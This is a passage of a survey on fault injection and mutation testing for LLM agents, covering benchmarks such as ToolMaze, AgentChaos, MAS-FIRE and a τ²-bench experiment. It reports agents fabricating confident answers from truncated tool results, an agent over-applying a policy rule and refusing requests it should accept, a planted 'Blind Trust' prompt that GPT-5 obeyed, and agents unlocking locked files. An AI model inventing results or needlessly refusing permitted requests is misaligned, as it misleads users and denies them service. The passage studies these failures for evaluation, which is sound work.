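One of Gupta's tasks is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a customer named Bob. At ε = 0.1, the program that rewords requests swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions. At ε = 0.2, it also paraphrases the request and adds irrelevant details and corrections. Bob should end up on the same flight whatever the wording, so a program can still check the final reservation. At λ = 0.2, each tool call has a 17.5% chance of a fault. Half of these faults are timeouts or rate-limit errors. The rest are results that are cut off, out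 of date or in a changed format.

A made-up example shows why k matters. Suppose an agent has two tasks, its runs are independent, and its chances of success are as follows.

| | Task A | Task B | R for one attempt | R for two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working tools | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Failing tools | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.585 |

The two-attempt figure for working tools is the average of 1.0² and 0.8². Tool faults lower this agent's success rate by 0.15 if it has to succeed once, but by 0.235 if it has to succeed twice in a row. A company that handles the same kind of request every day would care more about the second figure.

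Gupta measured only a few points of the surface, using 20 tasks, two attempts at each setting, three levels of rewording, and two tool conditions (no faults, or faults at λ = 0.2). Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both from 2024, each ran in a ReAct agent and a Reflexion agent. A ReAct agent alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, while a Reflexion agent also writes critiques of its failures and uses them in later attempts.

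Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the most heavily reworded requests. ReAct succeeded slightly more often than Reflexion, at 97.5% versus 96.3% with the original wording and 90.0% versus 86.3% with the heaviest rewording. Tool faults lowered ReAct's success rate by 7.5 percentage points and Reflexion's by 10. Gupta concludes that simpler agents hold up better under stress and suggests that self-reflection may amplify the effect of faults.

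The evidence for this is thin. Each of those success rates comes from 80 runs, so the two kinds of agent differ by one run on the original wording (78 successes against 77) and three on the heaviest rewording (72 against 69). ReAct also recovered from 38 of 47 visible tool errors and Reflexion from 35 of 52, which again favors ReAct but could easily be chance. Gupta's finding that request limits do the most damage rests on a similarly small difference, 75 successes in 80 runs against 77 with a mixture of faults. The paper also states that single-run success rates overstate reliability by 20–40%, but the largest gap in its breakdown by domain is between 87.5% for one attempt and 75% for two.

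Another drawback of random injection is that longer tasks tend to contain more faults. If each call has a 17.5% chance of a fault, a scheduling task that takes two calls has a 32% chance of containing at least one, and a travel task that takes five has a 62% chance. An agent that makes extra calls also encounters more faults, on average, than one that completes the same task with fewer.

### Explicit and silent faults, temporary and permanent

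Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, avoided this problem by fixing in advance which step would fail and what the agent would receive. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools. Each task has a clean version and four faulty ones, one for each combination of explicit or silent fault and temporary or permanent fault. A temporary fault affects only the first call to a tool, and a permanent one affects every call to it.

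Zhu and colleagues built each task from a graph of tool calls before writing the user's request, so they knew every valid route to the goal. A quarter of the tasks have only one route, and if a permanent fault blocks it, the agent should stop and report the problem. In the other tasks, at least one step has a substitute tool. The fault hits whichever tool the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by a lucky choice.

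The explicit faults are messages such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" or "Tool Permanently Removed". The silent ones are results that contradict themselves, break the laws of physics or lack a required field, so a careful agent has some chance of noticing them. A wrong but believable price for Davis's water bottle would be much harder to spot.

Zhu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They calculated the recovery rate only from runs in which the agent encountered the fault. It is the share of those runs in which the agent responded validly by retrying, switching to another route, or stopping for a justified reason. The averages here are for agents whose prompt warned them that tools might fail.

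| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents were good at retrying after an error message and bad at nearly everything else. The five agents in *AgentCheck* showed a similar split, passing 92% of the trials in which a tool failed to execute properly and 48% of those in which a tool returned bad data.

The warning in the prompt nearly doubled the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed when faults were injected, from 22% with a standard prompt to 42%, averaged over the four kinds of fault. The model completed 77% of the clean tasks. The warning was a few sentences that told the agent to check whether results made sense and to stop if no available tool could do a step. The standard prompt says that the agent must complete every part of the request and doesn't mention stopping, so some agents may have carried on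 with bad data because they were following that instruction. Injection therefore measures the model together with its agent configuration here.

### Invented answers

An agent that can't complete a task may admit it or make something up, and a plain success rate counts both as failures. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) measured the two separately in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. They gave agents eight tools that worked on real files, real databases and a local web server, then injected nine types of fault into 30 tasks. Each task had a known answer and more than one way to reach it. A language model compared every final answer with the known one and marked it as correct, fabricated (wrong or unsupported, but stated as fact) or an honest failure. The table gives the results for 2,100 runs with planned faults.

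| Agent's model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |

In one fabricated answer, the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 "across all rows". The correct figure was 48,750, but the tool had returned only half the rows and the agent had added those up. Truncated results led to fabrication in 38% of runs, more than any other fault. When the operating system denied access to a file, agents fabricated in only 15% of runs and reported failure honestly in 78%.

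Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content of the result caused the fabrication by changing only what the agent received and keeping the task, the tool and the moment of the fault fixed. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs after a misleading partial result, 20% after an empty one and 16% after an explicit refusal. This controlled comparison is the best evidence in the paper. The broader claim that the type of fault matters more than the model is weaker. Fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model for 3.8%, so most of the variance comes from something else.

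Kaynar and colleagues found that agents fabricated answers less often after many failed attempts, although one might expect more fabrication as agents run out of steps. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7% of runs, against 21% for those that retried at most once. When a call returned partial or garbled data, agents seldom repeated it and instead built an answer on the data. An instruction never to invent values reduced fabrication overall from 17.3% to 13.7% but didn't help with truncated results, presumably because the agents didn't know that anything was missing. Written reasoning reduced fabrication somewhat more. Agents without it fabricated in 25.6% of runs, though they gave correct answers just as often.

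These percentages don't show how much the faults lowered the agents' performance. Kaynar and colleagues also ran every task with working tools, but they don't report those results. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024 that might fail many of these tasks without any fault, so we can't tell from its 18.9% how much the faults hurt it.

The scores also depend on which repairs the experimenter allows. In the main experiment, agents could not change the permissions of a locked file. When Kaynar and colleagues removed that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers on the affected tasks rose from 10% to 82%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 0% to 4%. These rates don't show whether an agent should unlock a file that somebody has locked. On a real company's computers, it might be better for the agent to admit that it failed.

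### When a retry does harm

The injectors in ToolMaze and ReliabilityBench return an error message instead of running the tool. Since the tool did nothing, retrying is always safe, but after a real timeout, a retry may repeat an action that has already taken effect.

Xu, whose recorded model replies isolate the harness from the model, ran further trials in which the tool carried out the action but its reply was lost or delayed. The actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a support ticket, and moving a case from one status to another. Each of the three simpler harnesses repeated every alert and every ticket update. No status change was carried out twice, because the tool accepted a change only if the case still had its old status, and so rejected the second request. An experimenter who tested only status changes would have concluded that these harnesses were safe.

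The usual protection is to give every action an identifier and have the receiving system ignore any identifier it has already handled. This makes the action *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. In Xu's *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, the harness never repeated an action when it used identifiers but no follow-up check. However, in all 100 trials where it crashed just after acting, it couldn't determine afterwards whether the action had taken place. When it could query the receiving system, it could determine this in all 100.

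The full harness was safer but slower, handling about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. It also left the action unresolved in 75 of 100 trials with faults in saving its records. A success rate would count those 75 trials as failures, though for a bank transfer a developer might well prefer an unresolved action to a guess.

An evaluation suite that compares only final states could also miss the repeated ticket updates, because writing the same value twice leaves the ticket looking correct. Xu instead counted every operation the receiving system performed.

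### Faults in the model's replies

Other parts of an agent's surroundings can break besides its tools. *llmmas-otel*, the software described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), can also inject faults into calls to the model and messages between agents.

AgentChaos, a tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, concentrates on the model's replies. It intercepts the web traffic between the harness and the company that runs the model, and can replace a reply with a server error, delay it, empty it, cut it off at 30% of its length, scramble its characters or change its format. The fault can occur once, on every call, on a random 30% of calls, or on the first three calls. The tool has 65 configurations, including some with combined or specially placed faults.

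The project's website reports how much these faults reduced success on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The figures are in percentage points and are averaged over fault configurations.

| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
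| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

In the table, MapCoder, a pipeline in which each agent works on the previous one's output, comes last with all four models, but the order of the other three systems depends on the model. EvoMAC loses the least of the four systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but more than MAD and AutoGen with the other three models. The table therefore supports only part of the website's claim that the ranking is identical for all four models, which would mean that a system's robustness depends on its design and not on the model.

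It makes sense that the choice of model matters little here, because when the provider returns a server error, the model has produced nothing and the harness has to handle the error. Systems tended to detect server errors and timeouts and try again. Truncated replies did more damage because they looked like valid output and passed from one agent to the next.

### Faults between agents

In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into systems of cooperating agents in three ways. They modified prompts, for example by giving one agent two conflicting roles or making the user's request ambiguous. They rewrote agents' outputs before they reached their recipients, inserting false facts, impossible plans or wrong tool arguments. They also rerouted messages, so that an agent received its own message back, many copies of one message, or messages meant for another agent.

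Jia and colleagues score robustness as the share of the tasks a system solves without faults that it still solves with them. MetaGPT, which writes code in a fixed sequence of roles, kept only 44% to 56% of its solved tasks when one agent issued an impossible plan. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables and has a judge agent that can send work back for correction, kept more than 89%. Message faults, which could be injected only into MetaGPT, had little effect. It kept over 93% of its solved tasks because ordinary code filters out duplicate and misdirected messages before any model receives them.

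The judge agent is a plausible explanation for the difference, but these comparisons don't prove it because the tasks differed as well as the designs. The scores also rely on a single fault-free run per task, so the baseline includes some tasks that the system passed by luck. A few of those would fail on a second run even without a fault.

The most surprising result came from a fault named Blind Trust, in which Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to trust the answering agent unconditionally, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the system still solved 6% of the tasks it had solved without the fault, compared with 71% for DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model. GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction and accepted the errors, while DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it and checked the work.

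DeepSeek-V3 may not deserve the better grade. A developer who writes "do not issue refunds above 100" wants a model that follows the instruction even when it seems odd, and the judge in this experiment could not detect that somebody had tampered with its prompt. Blind Trust may measure obedience more than robustness, and whether obedience is a weakness depends on who wrote the instruction.

### Difficult users and unreliable tools

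Users also give agents bad input. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of noise with unreliable tools, using tasks from τ²-bench and two other sources. It injects user requests that are ambiguous, contradictory or padded with irrelevant detail, or that drift off topic or test the agent's limits. It also injects failed tool calls and tool results that are incomplete, wrong, misleading or bloated.

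Wang and colleagues had a language model write the noise. They repeatedly adjusted its instructions to find noise that lowered a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while leaving the task solvable, then used the same instructions for every agent. Because these conditions were deliberately difficult, the results don't estimate how much performance an agent would lose in ordinary use.

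Across 24 models, noise reduced success by an average of 20.8% relative to clean runs. Tool noise reduced it more than user noise did. GPT-5.2, for example, solved 81% of the τ²-bench tasks without noise, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can often guess what a confused user meant, but not what a database contains.

They also varied when the noise appeared, and for most models it did more damage in the middle of a task than near the beginning or the end. They suggest that an agent is still cautious early on and has few decisions left at the end, while in the middle it acts confidently on whatever it has collected. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the pattern means two experiments with the same fault could get different results only because one injected it later.

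### Which faults do the most damage?

In nearly all of these experiments, agents coped well with a temporary, visible error. Bad data without an error message was more dangerous in most of them, whether it came from a tool, as in ToolMaze and the fabrication study, or from a truncated model reply, as in AgentChaos.

The exception is Wang and colleagues, who found that failed tool calls were the most harmful kind of tool noise and incomplete results were among the mildest. How long a fault lasts may explain some of the disagreement. In ToolMaze, permanent explicit faults were far harder to handle than temporary ones, and an agent that can't get any data from a tool may have no way forward. The severity of the bad data matters too, because an incomplete result could be missing one field or half its rows, and only the missing rows would change a revenue total by a third.

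### Are stronger models more robust?

Stronger models usually complete more tasks when faults are present. In the fabrication study, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave correct answers in 33% of runs and the 8-billion version in 19%, while the two newer models were above 60%. This is partly because stronger models complete more tasks under any conditions. It is much less clear whether faults reduce their performance by a smaller share.

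Across the six models in their set whose weights are public, Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in success on clean tasks but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. They conclude that recovery is a separate ability that doesn't come automatically with scale. The fit is shaky, however, because three of the six are Qwen models with between 27 and 397 billion parameters, and all three solved about 42% of the clean tasks with the standard prompt. Size made no difference to clean success within that family, so much of the slope must come from differences between developers.

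The evidence on reasoning models is also mixed. Wang and colleagues report that models that reason at length before answering are less robust in most settings than models that don't, because they tend to build elaborate explanations around the noise. But in their own τ²-bench tests with tool noise, most of the models they tested in both modes were more robust with reasoning on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 22% of its successes with reasoning on and 32% with it off. GLM-4.6 lost 25% and 35%. Kaynar and colleagues found that written reasoning reduced fabrication.

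A stronger model can also fail in worse ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers nearly twice as often as Llama 3.1 70B but fabricated answers just as often, so a larger share of its failures were confident wrong answers. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 kept 45% of its solved tasks when the planted fault was a false fact in MetaGPT, compared with 23% for DeepSeek-V3, but it did far worse than DeepSeek-V3 when the fault was an instruction to trust everything. A ranking of models by robustness would therefore depend on which faults the experimenter chose.

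### Why the scores aren't comparable

The studies would report different numbers even for identical runs, because they score them differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the standard prompt, completed 77% of ToolMaze's clean tasks and 49% of those with a temporary explicit fault. The table shows this result under four of the scoring methods.

| Score | Used by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with faults | Kaynar and colleagues | 49% |
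| Drop in percentage points | AgentChaos | 28 points |
| Drop relative to clean success | Wang and colleagues | 36% |
| Share of solved tasks still solved | Jia and colleagues | 64% at most |

The last figure is an upper limit because some of the tasks Claude completed with a fault may be ones it had failed without one. Measuring the drop in percentage points also favours weak agents, since an agent that solves only 20% of the clean tasks can't lose more than 20 points.

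The faults differ even more than the formulas. Wang and colleagues kept every task solvable, so in principle a perfect agent's score wouldn't drop. AgentChaos includes faults that affect every call to the model. If every call returns a server error, no agent can solve the problem, so the resulting drop doesn't measure the agent's quality. ToolMaze includes tasks that an agent can't complete, but gives it credit for stopping.

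Faults with the same name can put agents in different situations. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) examines how an agent's reaction to the same error changes with the way the error reaches it. *SSCBench* (2026) distinguishes runs in which later tool calls reveal the true data from runs in which the agent never has a chance to see it.

Comparing two agents is safest within one benchmark, with the same faults, prompt and scoring rule. Even then, a good score may have little to do with how well an agent handles faults. In the fabrication study, the injector was supposed to truncate a tool's result in 307 runs, but in 84 of them it changed nothing because the tool had returned a single row, an error or something else that the injector couldn't shorten. Correct answers in those runs still counted as recoveries, although no fault had been injected.

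## The case that one score cannot show whether faults are detected

A good fault-injection score can come from runs in which the injected fault never took effect. Mutation scores have a similar weakness, because a mutant may survive either because the tests are poor or because the planted fault had no effect that mattered. Sceptics argue that a single score mixes these cases, so neither a low score nor a high one shows whether an evaluation suite would detect that an agent had become worse.

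### From a planted fault to a failed test

Software testers describe four steps by which a fault leads to a failed test. The test must *reach* the fault by running the faulty code. The fault must then *infect* the program's state by making some value wrong. The wrong value must *propagate* to a place the test can access, and a check in the test must *reveal* it.

*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) illustrates the chain with a subscription account that has 10 in its wallet. Charging the monthly fee takes the 10 and activates the membership. The program deactivates a membership if the wallet falls below zero, but a mutant changes this to "zero or below", so a customer who has just paid loses the membership. The test checks that the charge went through and that the wallet is empty, so it passes. The membership status is still wrong when the test ends, but the test doesn't check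 it.

Du and colleagues followed more than 40,000 mutants from ten open-source projects through 1.1 million test runs. Infection rates ranged from 64% to 94%, and 85% to 93% of infections propagated. They estimate that 18.5% to 89.4% of surviving mutants could have been killed by checking values that were already wrong when the existing tests ran. Because this range is so wide, we can infer very little from survival alone about why the tests missed a mutant.

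Researchers can sort surviving faults by cause in ordinary programs. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019), in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, deleted the entire contents of functions and collected 312 cases in which the tests still passed. In 63% of them, the fault changed the program's state while the tests ran, so the tests mostly needed better checks rather than new inputs. In one example, a faulty function reports that every set is empty. The test computes the overlap of two sets with no common elements, and the program still returns the right answer because that overlap is empty.

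This sorting is harder for agents. Du and colleagues ran each original test ten times and excluded inconsistent results, so that any remaining difference came from the mutant. Agents' results vary so much between runs that the same filter would exclude most of them. Testers can still use cruder evidence, such as whether the task involved the changed tool, whether the agent called it, and what the database contained at the end.

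### Four reasons why a mutant survives

Suppose a tester deletes the sentence in the shop's policy that requires a customer's confirmation, and the suite's result stays the same. The table lists four explanations.

| What happened | Where the chain broke | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| No task involved a return or an exchange | Reach | The choice of tasks |
| The agent asked for confirmation anyway | Infect or propagate | Possibly nothing |
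| The agent stopped asking, and the grader passed the runs | Reveal | The grader |
| Two of 100 tasks failed, but the pass rate stayed within its usual range | After reveal | The way the suite adds up its results |

Three of these are defects of the evaluation, and each needs a different fix. Writing more tasks won't help if the grader can't detect a missing confirmation. *trajectory-judge* (2026) examines this weakness in outcome-only judges. If the agent asked for confirmation anyway, the suite may not be defective.

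The best direct evidence that agents work around planted faults comes from Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*. They planted 61 faults in four customer-service agents and ran only the tests related to each fault, so the tests are unlikely to have missed the changed part. A language model judged each conversation without seeing the tool calls. On average over five runs, the tests killed 28 of the 32 mutants with a changed policy rule but only 17 of the 29 with a broken tool. For the retail agent, they killed 3.4 of the 8 mutants with a broken tool.

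Lin and colleagues give two reasons for the low retail figure. The agent often ignored the tool's wrong value and worked out the correct one from the rest of the conversation. At other times it noticed that the result was wrong and transferred the customer to a human, as its policy required, and the judge called the run inconclusive. They regard both as limitations of a judge that sees only the conversation. That is fair if the aim is to find broken tools before a release. But the agent either gave the customer the right answer or followed its policy, so a failing grade would have been unfair to it.

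### Seven defects in an airline agent

Yadav's experiment with τ²-bench contains a plausible example of each of the four explanations. It compares two evaluation suites for the same airline agent. The first is the benchmark's 50 hand-written tasks. A language model generated the second by reading the agent's policy and tool definitions, extracting 30 requirements, and writing three scenarios for each: a routine request, an edge case, and a difficult but harmless customer.

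Yadav then planted seven defects, one at a time, and ran every scenario once on the original agent and once on each defective version. A suite detects a defect if its pass rate drops by more than 0.10 and a 95% interval for the drop excludes zero. The interval comes from randomly resampling the scenarios 2,000 times and recalculating the drop each time. Yadav fixed the detection rule before running the experiment.

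The table shows the drop in pass rate. A negative number means the defective agent did better. The "ceiling" is the largest drop that the defect could cause through the tasks known to involve it. A dash means Yadav gives no ceiling.

| Defect | Hand-written: drop | Ceiling | Generated: drop | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the 24-hour cancellation rule | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Change a "cannot" in the policy to "can" | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
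| Remove the cancellation tool | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Rename a parameter of one tool | 0.12 | – | 0.10 | – |
| Always transfer the customer to a human | −0.02 | 0.10 | **0.14** | 0.10 |
| Keep only the first 40% of the policy | 0.14 | – | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Keep only the last four turns of the conversation | −0.08 | – | −0.04 | – |

The generated suite detected one of the seven defects, the forced transfers, and the hand-written suite detected none. Two drops on the hand-written tasks were larger than 0.10, but their intervals included zero. With the renamed parameter, the agent passed 9 fewer of the 90 generated scenarios, a drop that equals the 0.10 threshold but doesn't exceed it.

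The generated suite's one detection, against none for the hand-written suite, is no reason to prefer generated suites. When Yadav drew 20 random samples of 50 generated scenarios, to match the size of the hand-written suite, no defect was detectable in a majority of them. The original agent also passed 88% of the generated scenarios but only 50% of the hand-written tasks, so the generated suite had more passes that a defect could turn into failures.

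### The most a defect can lower the score

Suppose a suite has N tasks, and the original agent passes b of the tasks that involve the part a tester is about to break. A task that already fails can't fail any harder. The defect can therefore turn at most b passes into failures, which lowers the pass rate by at most

b / N.

A tester can calculate this ceiling before planting any faults, from one clean run of the suite and a list of the tasks that involve each tool or rule.

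Seven of the 50 hand-written airline tasks involve the cancellation tool, and the original agent passed three of them. Failing all three would lower the pass rate by only 3/50, or 0.06, so the loss of those tasks could never produce a drop above 0.10. All three did fail once Yadav removed the tool. The total number of passes nevertheless rose from 25 to 27, because the agent passed five more of the other 43 tasks, which don't involve the tool. A developer who looked only at the pass rate would think that the agent had improved slightly.

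The same thing happened when Yadav repeated two of the defects in retail. Without the tool for exchanging delivered items, the agent failed all six of the relevant tasks it had previously passed, but its total passes rose from 20 to 21 out of 48.

Yadav could list the affected tasks for five of the seven airline defects. For four of those five, the ceiling was 0.10 or lower on both suites. This count depends heavily on the threshold, which Yadav describes as a convention. It falls to three at 0.09, two at 0.08 and one at 0.05. But lowering the threshold to 0.05 would add only one detection, the renamed parameter on the generated suite. The other drops would still be too small to distinguish from chance, so both low ceilings and random variation make defects hard to detect.

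To detect the complete loss of one tool under this rule, a suite of 50 tasks needs at least six that use the tool and that the agent normally passes. A suite of 90 needs at least ten. Adding tasks about other subjects makes the loss harder to detect, because N grows while b stays the same. Tasks that the agent usually fails don't help either. The agent was already failing four of the seven cancellation tasks, so losing the tool could not lower its score on them. A benchmark hard enough to rank the best models may therefore be poor at detecting regressions.

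A fault that could lower the pass rate a lot may still go undetected. Cutting the policy to its first 40% affected 51 of the 90 generated scenarios and could have lowered the pass rate by 0.49, but it lowered it by only 0.02. This looks like an agent working around a fault. It may have used what was left of the policy or general knowledge of how airlines work, but Yadav doesn't establish which. The deleted 24-hour rule is a clearer case because none of the 90 generated scenarios tested it, so the generated suite could not have detected the deletion.

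### Scoring only the affected tasks

Calculating the pass rate only for tasks that involve the changed part can reveal a loss that the average hides. Yadav did this after seeing the main results. With the cancellation tool missing, the pass rate fell by 3/7 (0.43) on the hand-written tasks and 8/12 (0.67) on the generated ones. With the exchange tool missing in retail, it fell by 6/14 (0.43). All three intervals exclude zero, so conversations that had seemed to show a small change, or even an improvement, now showed a serious fault.

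With only seven tasks, though, a few lucky runs can change the score a lot. Yadav ran the seven airline tasks three more times each with and without the tool. The agent passed 3 of 21 runs with the tool, all on the same task, and 0 of 21 without it. Two of the three original passes had therefore been lucky, and the drop in pass rate shrank from 0.43 to 0.14. Removing the tool could hardly lower the score, because the agent rarely passed these tasks even with it.

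The reruns also show that a ceiling calculated from one clean run is uncertain, although Yadav doesn't recalculate it. If the original agent passes about one of the seven tasks on average, losing the tool can lower the suite's expected pass rate by only about 1/50, or 0.02, rather than 0.06.

Scoring the affected tasks separately also showed that one of the planted defects had improved the agent's results. When Yadav deleted the 24-hour cancellation rule, the agent passed six of the 13 hand-written tasks that involve it, up from two. Yadav explains that the original agent applied the rule too broadly and refused requests it should have accepted. A conventional mutation test would count this mutant as killed, but Yadav counts only drops in the score, so the mutant survives. That seems right for a test meant to warn of regressions, but it means the surviving mutant is neither equivalent to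 the original agent nor, on these tasks, a fault.

### A defect that coverage did not predict

Scoring only the affected tasks requires knowing which tasks those are. The list of affected tasks was badly incomplete for the defect that made the agent always transfer customers to a human. Only 8 of the 50 hand-written tasks and 9 of the 90 generated scenarios involved a transfer, but the defect raised the share of hand-written airline conversations containing a transfer from 36% to 84%.

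The drop on the generated suite was therefore 0.14, above the supposed ceiling of 0.10. In retail, neither suite had any listed tasks, so the ceiling was zero, yet the hand-written suite detected the defect with a drop of 0.17. Restricting the score to the listed tasks would have made detection worse, because the interval for those tasks alone included zero on both airline suites.

The hand-written airline suite did not detect the defect, even though most of its conversations now ended in a transfer to a human. The grader is probably part of the reason. When the correct outcome is to change nothing, a check of the final database also passes an agent that only transfers the customer.

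Yadav suggests grouping conversations by what the agent does in them, such as changing a record, refusing a request or transferring the customer. A tester could then look for sudden shifts between these groups. A jump from 36% to 84% would be hard to overlook. Yadav hasn't tested the idea, and a shift would show that behaviour had changed, but not that it had become worse.

Including difficult customers may also help. Samples of 30 generated scenarios that mixed routine and difficult requests detected the forced transfers in 5 of 20 draws, while the 30 routine requests alone detected no defects. The mixed samples also covered different requirements, which may explain some of the difference.

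The study is small. One model, gpt-5.6-luna, played the agent, the customer and the judge, so all three may have had the same blind spots. Except in the reruns, each scenario ran once per version of the agent. The airline agent had one example of each type of defect, and Yadav chose the two to repeat in retail after seeing the airline results. The detection counts of one in seven and none in seven therefore don't estimate how often evaluation suites miss real regressions. The ceiling, however, follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any suite that reports an average pass rate, as long as the list of affected tasks is complete.

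### Mutants that no test can kill

A tester could examine every task separately and still not know whether a better test would have killed a surviving mutant, because no test can kill an equivalent mutant. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 4% to 39% of mutants in real software are equivalent. Leaving them in the score's denominator makes a test suite look worse than it is, and wrongly removing other mutants as equivalent makes it look better.

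No program can identify every equivalent mutant. Suppose that one could. Take any program P, and write a function that runs P and then returns 0. Now make a mutant that returns 1 instead. If P stops, the two functions return different results. If P runs forever, neither function returns anything, so the mutant is equivalent. The supposed program could therefore determine whether any given P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

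Some cases are still easy. In the `smaller` example, replacing `<` with `<=` clearly makes no difference. Shu and colleagues found that language models trained on labelled examples identified equivalent mutants in Java and C better than ten older methods did. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports even better results for an easier set of mutants, many of which were identical to the original or added only a misleading comment, such as one describing a nonexistent bug. A language model combined with a simple program that strips comments found 96% of the equivalent mutants, and 95% of the mutants it labelled equivalent really were.

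Human judgement isn't a reliable substitute. *Cerebro* (2021) cites early research in which people misjudged about 20% of mutants. It also distinguishes equivalent mutants from "stubborn" ones, which are possible but very hard to kill. A tester who has failed to kill a mutant may never find out which kind it is.

How much equivalent mutants matter depends on what the mutants are used for. At Meta, engineers see only the tests produced from mutants, so an equivalent mutant wastes computing time but doesn't mislead anyone. Shu and colleagues also note that industrial users don't regard equivalent mutants as the main obstacle to mutation testing. The problem is more serious when the mutation score is used as a grade, because every mistake about whether a mutant is equivalent changes the score's denominator.

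### When the agent makes up for the fault

Turing's proof depends on programs that may run forever. An agent with limits on its steps and messages always stops, so in principle a tester could compare it with its mutant on every possible conversation, but there are far too many of them, and each could go differently if repeated.

Bhardwaj's definition of equivalence, which requires identical output distributions, is also too strict to use as it stands. Changing one word of a prompt will usually shift the model's probabilities a little, so hardly any mutant would count as equivalent, even though many would make no practical difference. The tester has to decide how large a difference matters, and the score depends on that decision.

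It is harder to decide whether a mutant is equivalent when the agent compensates for faults. Suppose a broken lookup tool returns the wrong price for Mei Davis's water bottle, and the agent notices in nine runs out of ten because the order total doesn't add up. In the tenth run, it tells Davis the wrong price. This mutant isn't equivalent, but it will usually pass a suite that runs each task once. With the same broken tool, a better model might notice every time, and the mutant would then be equivalent in practice.

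Testers call it failed error propagation when a program masks an error. A deterministic program that masks an error does so every time it gets the same input, but an agent may mask the error in one run and not in another.

How a tester counts such mutants can change the score a lot. Imagine a suite that kills six of ten mutants. Of the four survivors, two are in parts of the agent that no task reached, and the agent compensated for the other two. The same runs give a score of 0.60 if all ten mutants count, 0.75 if the tester leaves out the two that the agent compensated for, and 1.00 if the tester leaves out every mutant that no test distinguished from the original. Kahani and Bagherzadeh used this last kind of rule with their full set of tests, and it removed 11 of the 47 mutants with deleted agent instructions from their K-Struct scores.

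### Probing for changed behaviour

Proponents of mutation testing respond by counting a mutant only after showing that it behaves differently from the original. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) builds this into a method for developing agents. One language model writes tests from a specification, and another revises the agent's prompt until the agent passes them. A third then adds faults to the finished prompt without seeing the tests. Given an intent, such as "skip identity checks", it rewrites the prompt into one that a careless developer could plausibly have written.

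Before the tests run, an *activation probe* checks whether the fault has taken effect. The probe is a separate test case that tries to trigger the planted behaviour, for example with a customer who asks to cancel an order without proving who they are. If the agent still insists on the identity check after five attempts, Rehan excludes the mutant from the score. A remaining mutant counts as killed if at least one test fails.

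Rehan tried this on four agents, which handled customer support, data analysis, technical incidents and expense claims, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every role. About 87% of the intents produced a mutant with changed behaviour. For the first version of each agent, the tests killed between 86% and 100% of these mutants on average. For a second version with extended requirements, they killed all of them.

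The few surviving mutants were informative. In one of three runs, the tests did not detect that the data-analysis agent was making up numbers. In both successful runs for the incident agent, the tests missed a mutant that skipped looking up the official procedure. A developer can immediately write a test for either fault.

This method deals with two of the four explanations quite well. A mutant that has passed a sound probe can't be equivalent, because the probe is a test that distinguishes the mutant from the original. The loss of one tool also can't be hidden in an average, because a single failed test is enough to kill the mutant. Under that rule, the three failed cancellation tasks in Yadav's experiment would have killed the mutant.

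But chance failures would kill mutants too. Rehan recommends running each test 10 to 50 times before an agent goes into production, but didn't do so in the experiment. If a suite has 40 independent tests and each fails by chance 2% of the time, an unchanged agent will fail at least one test in 55% of runs of the suite.

The high scores may also be partly due to the specification, which is given to the model that writes the tests. It lists the intents and describes them as failures that the tests must detect. Seeing a list of likely faults should help the model write a better suite.

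### What the probe filters out

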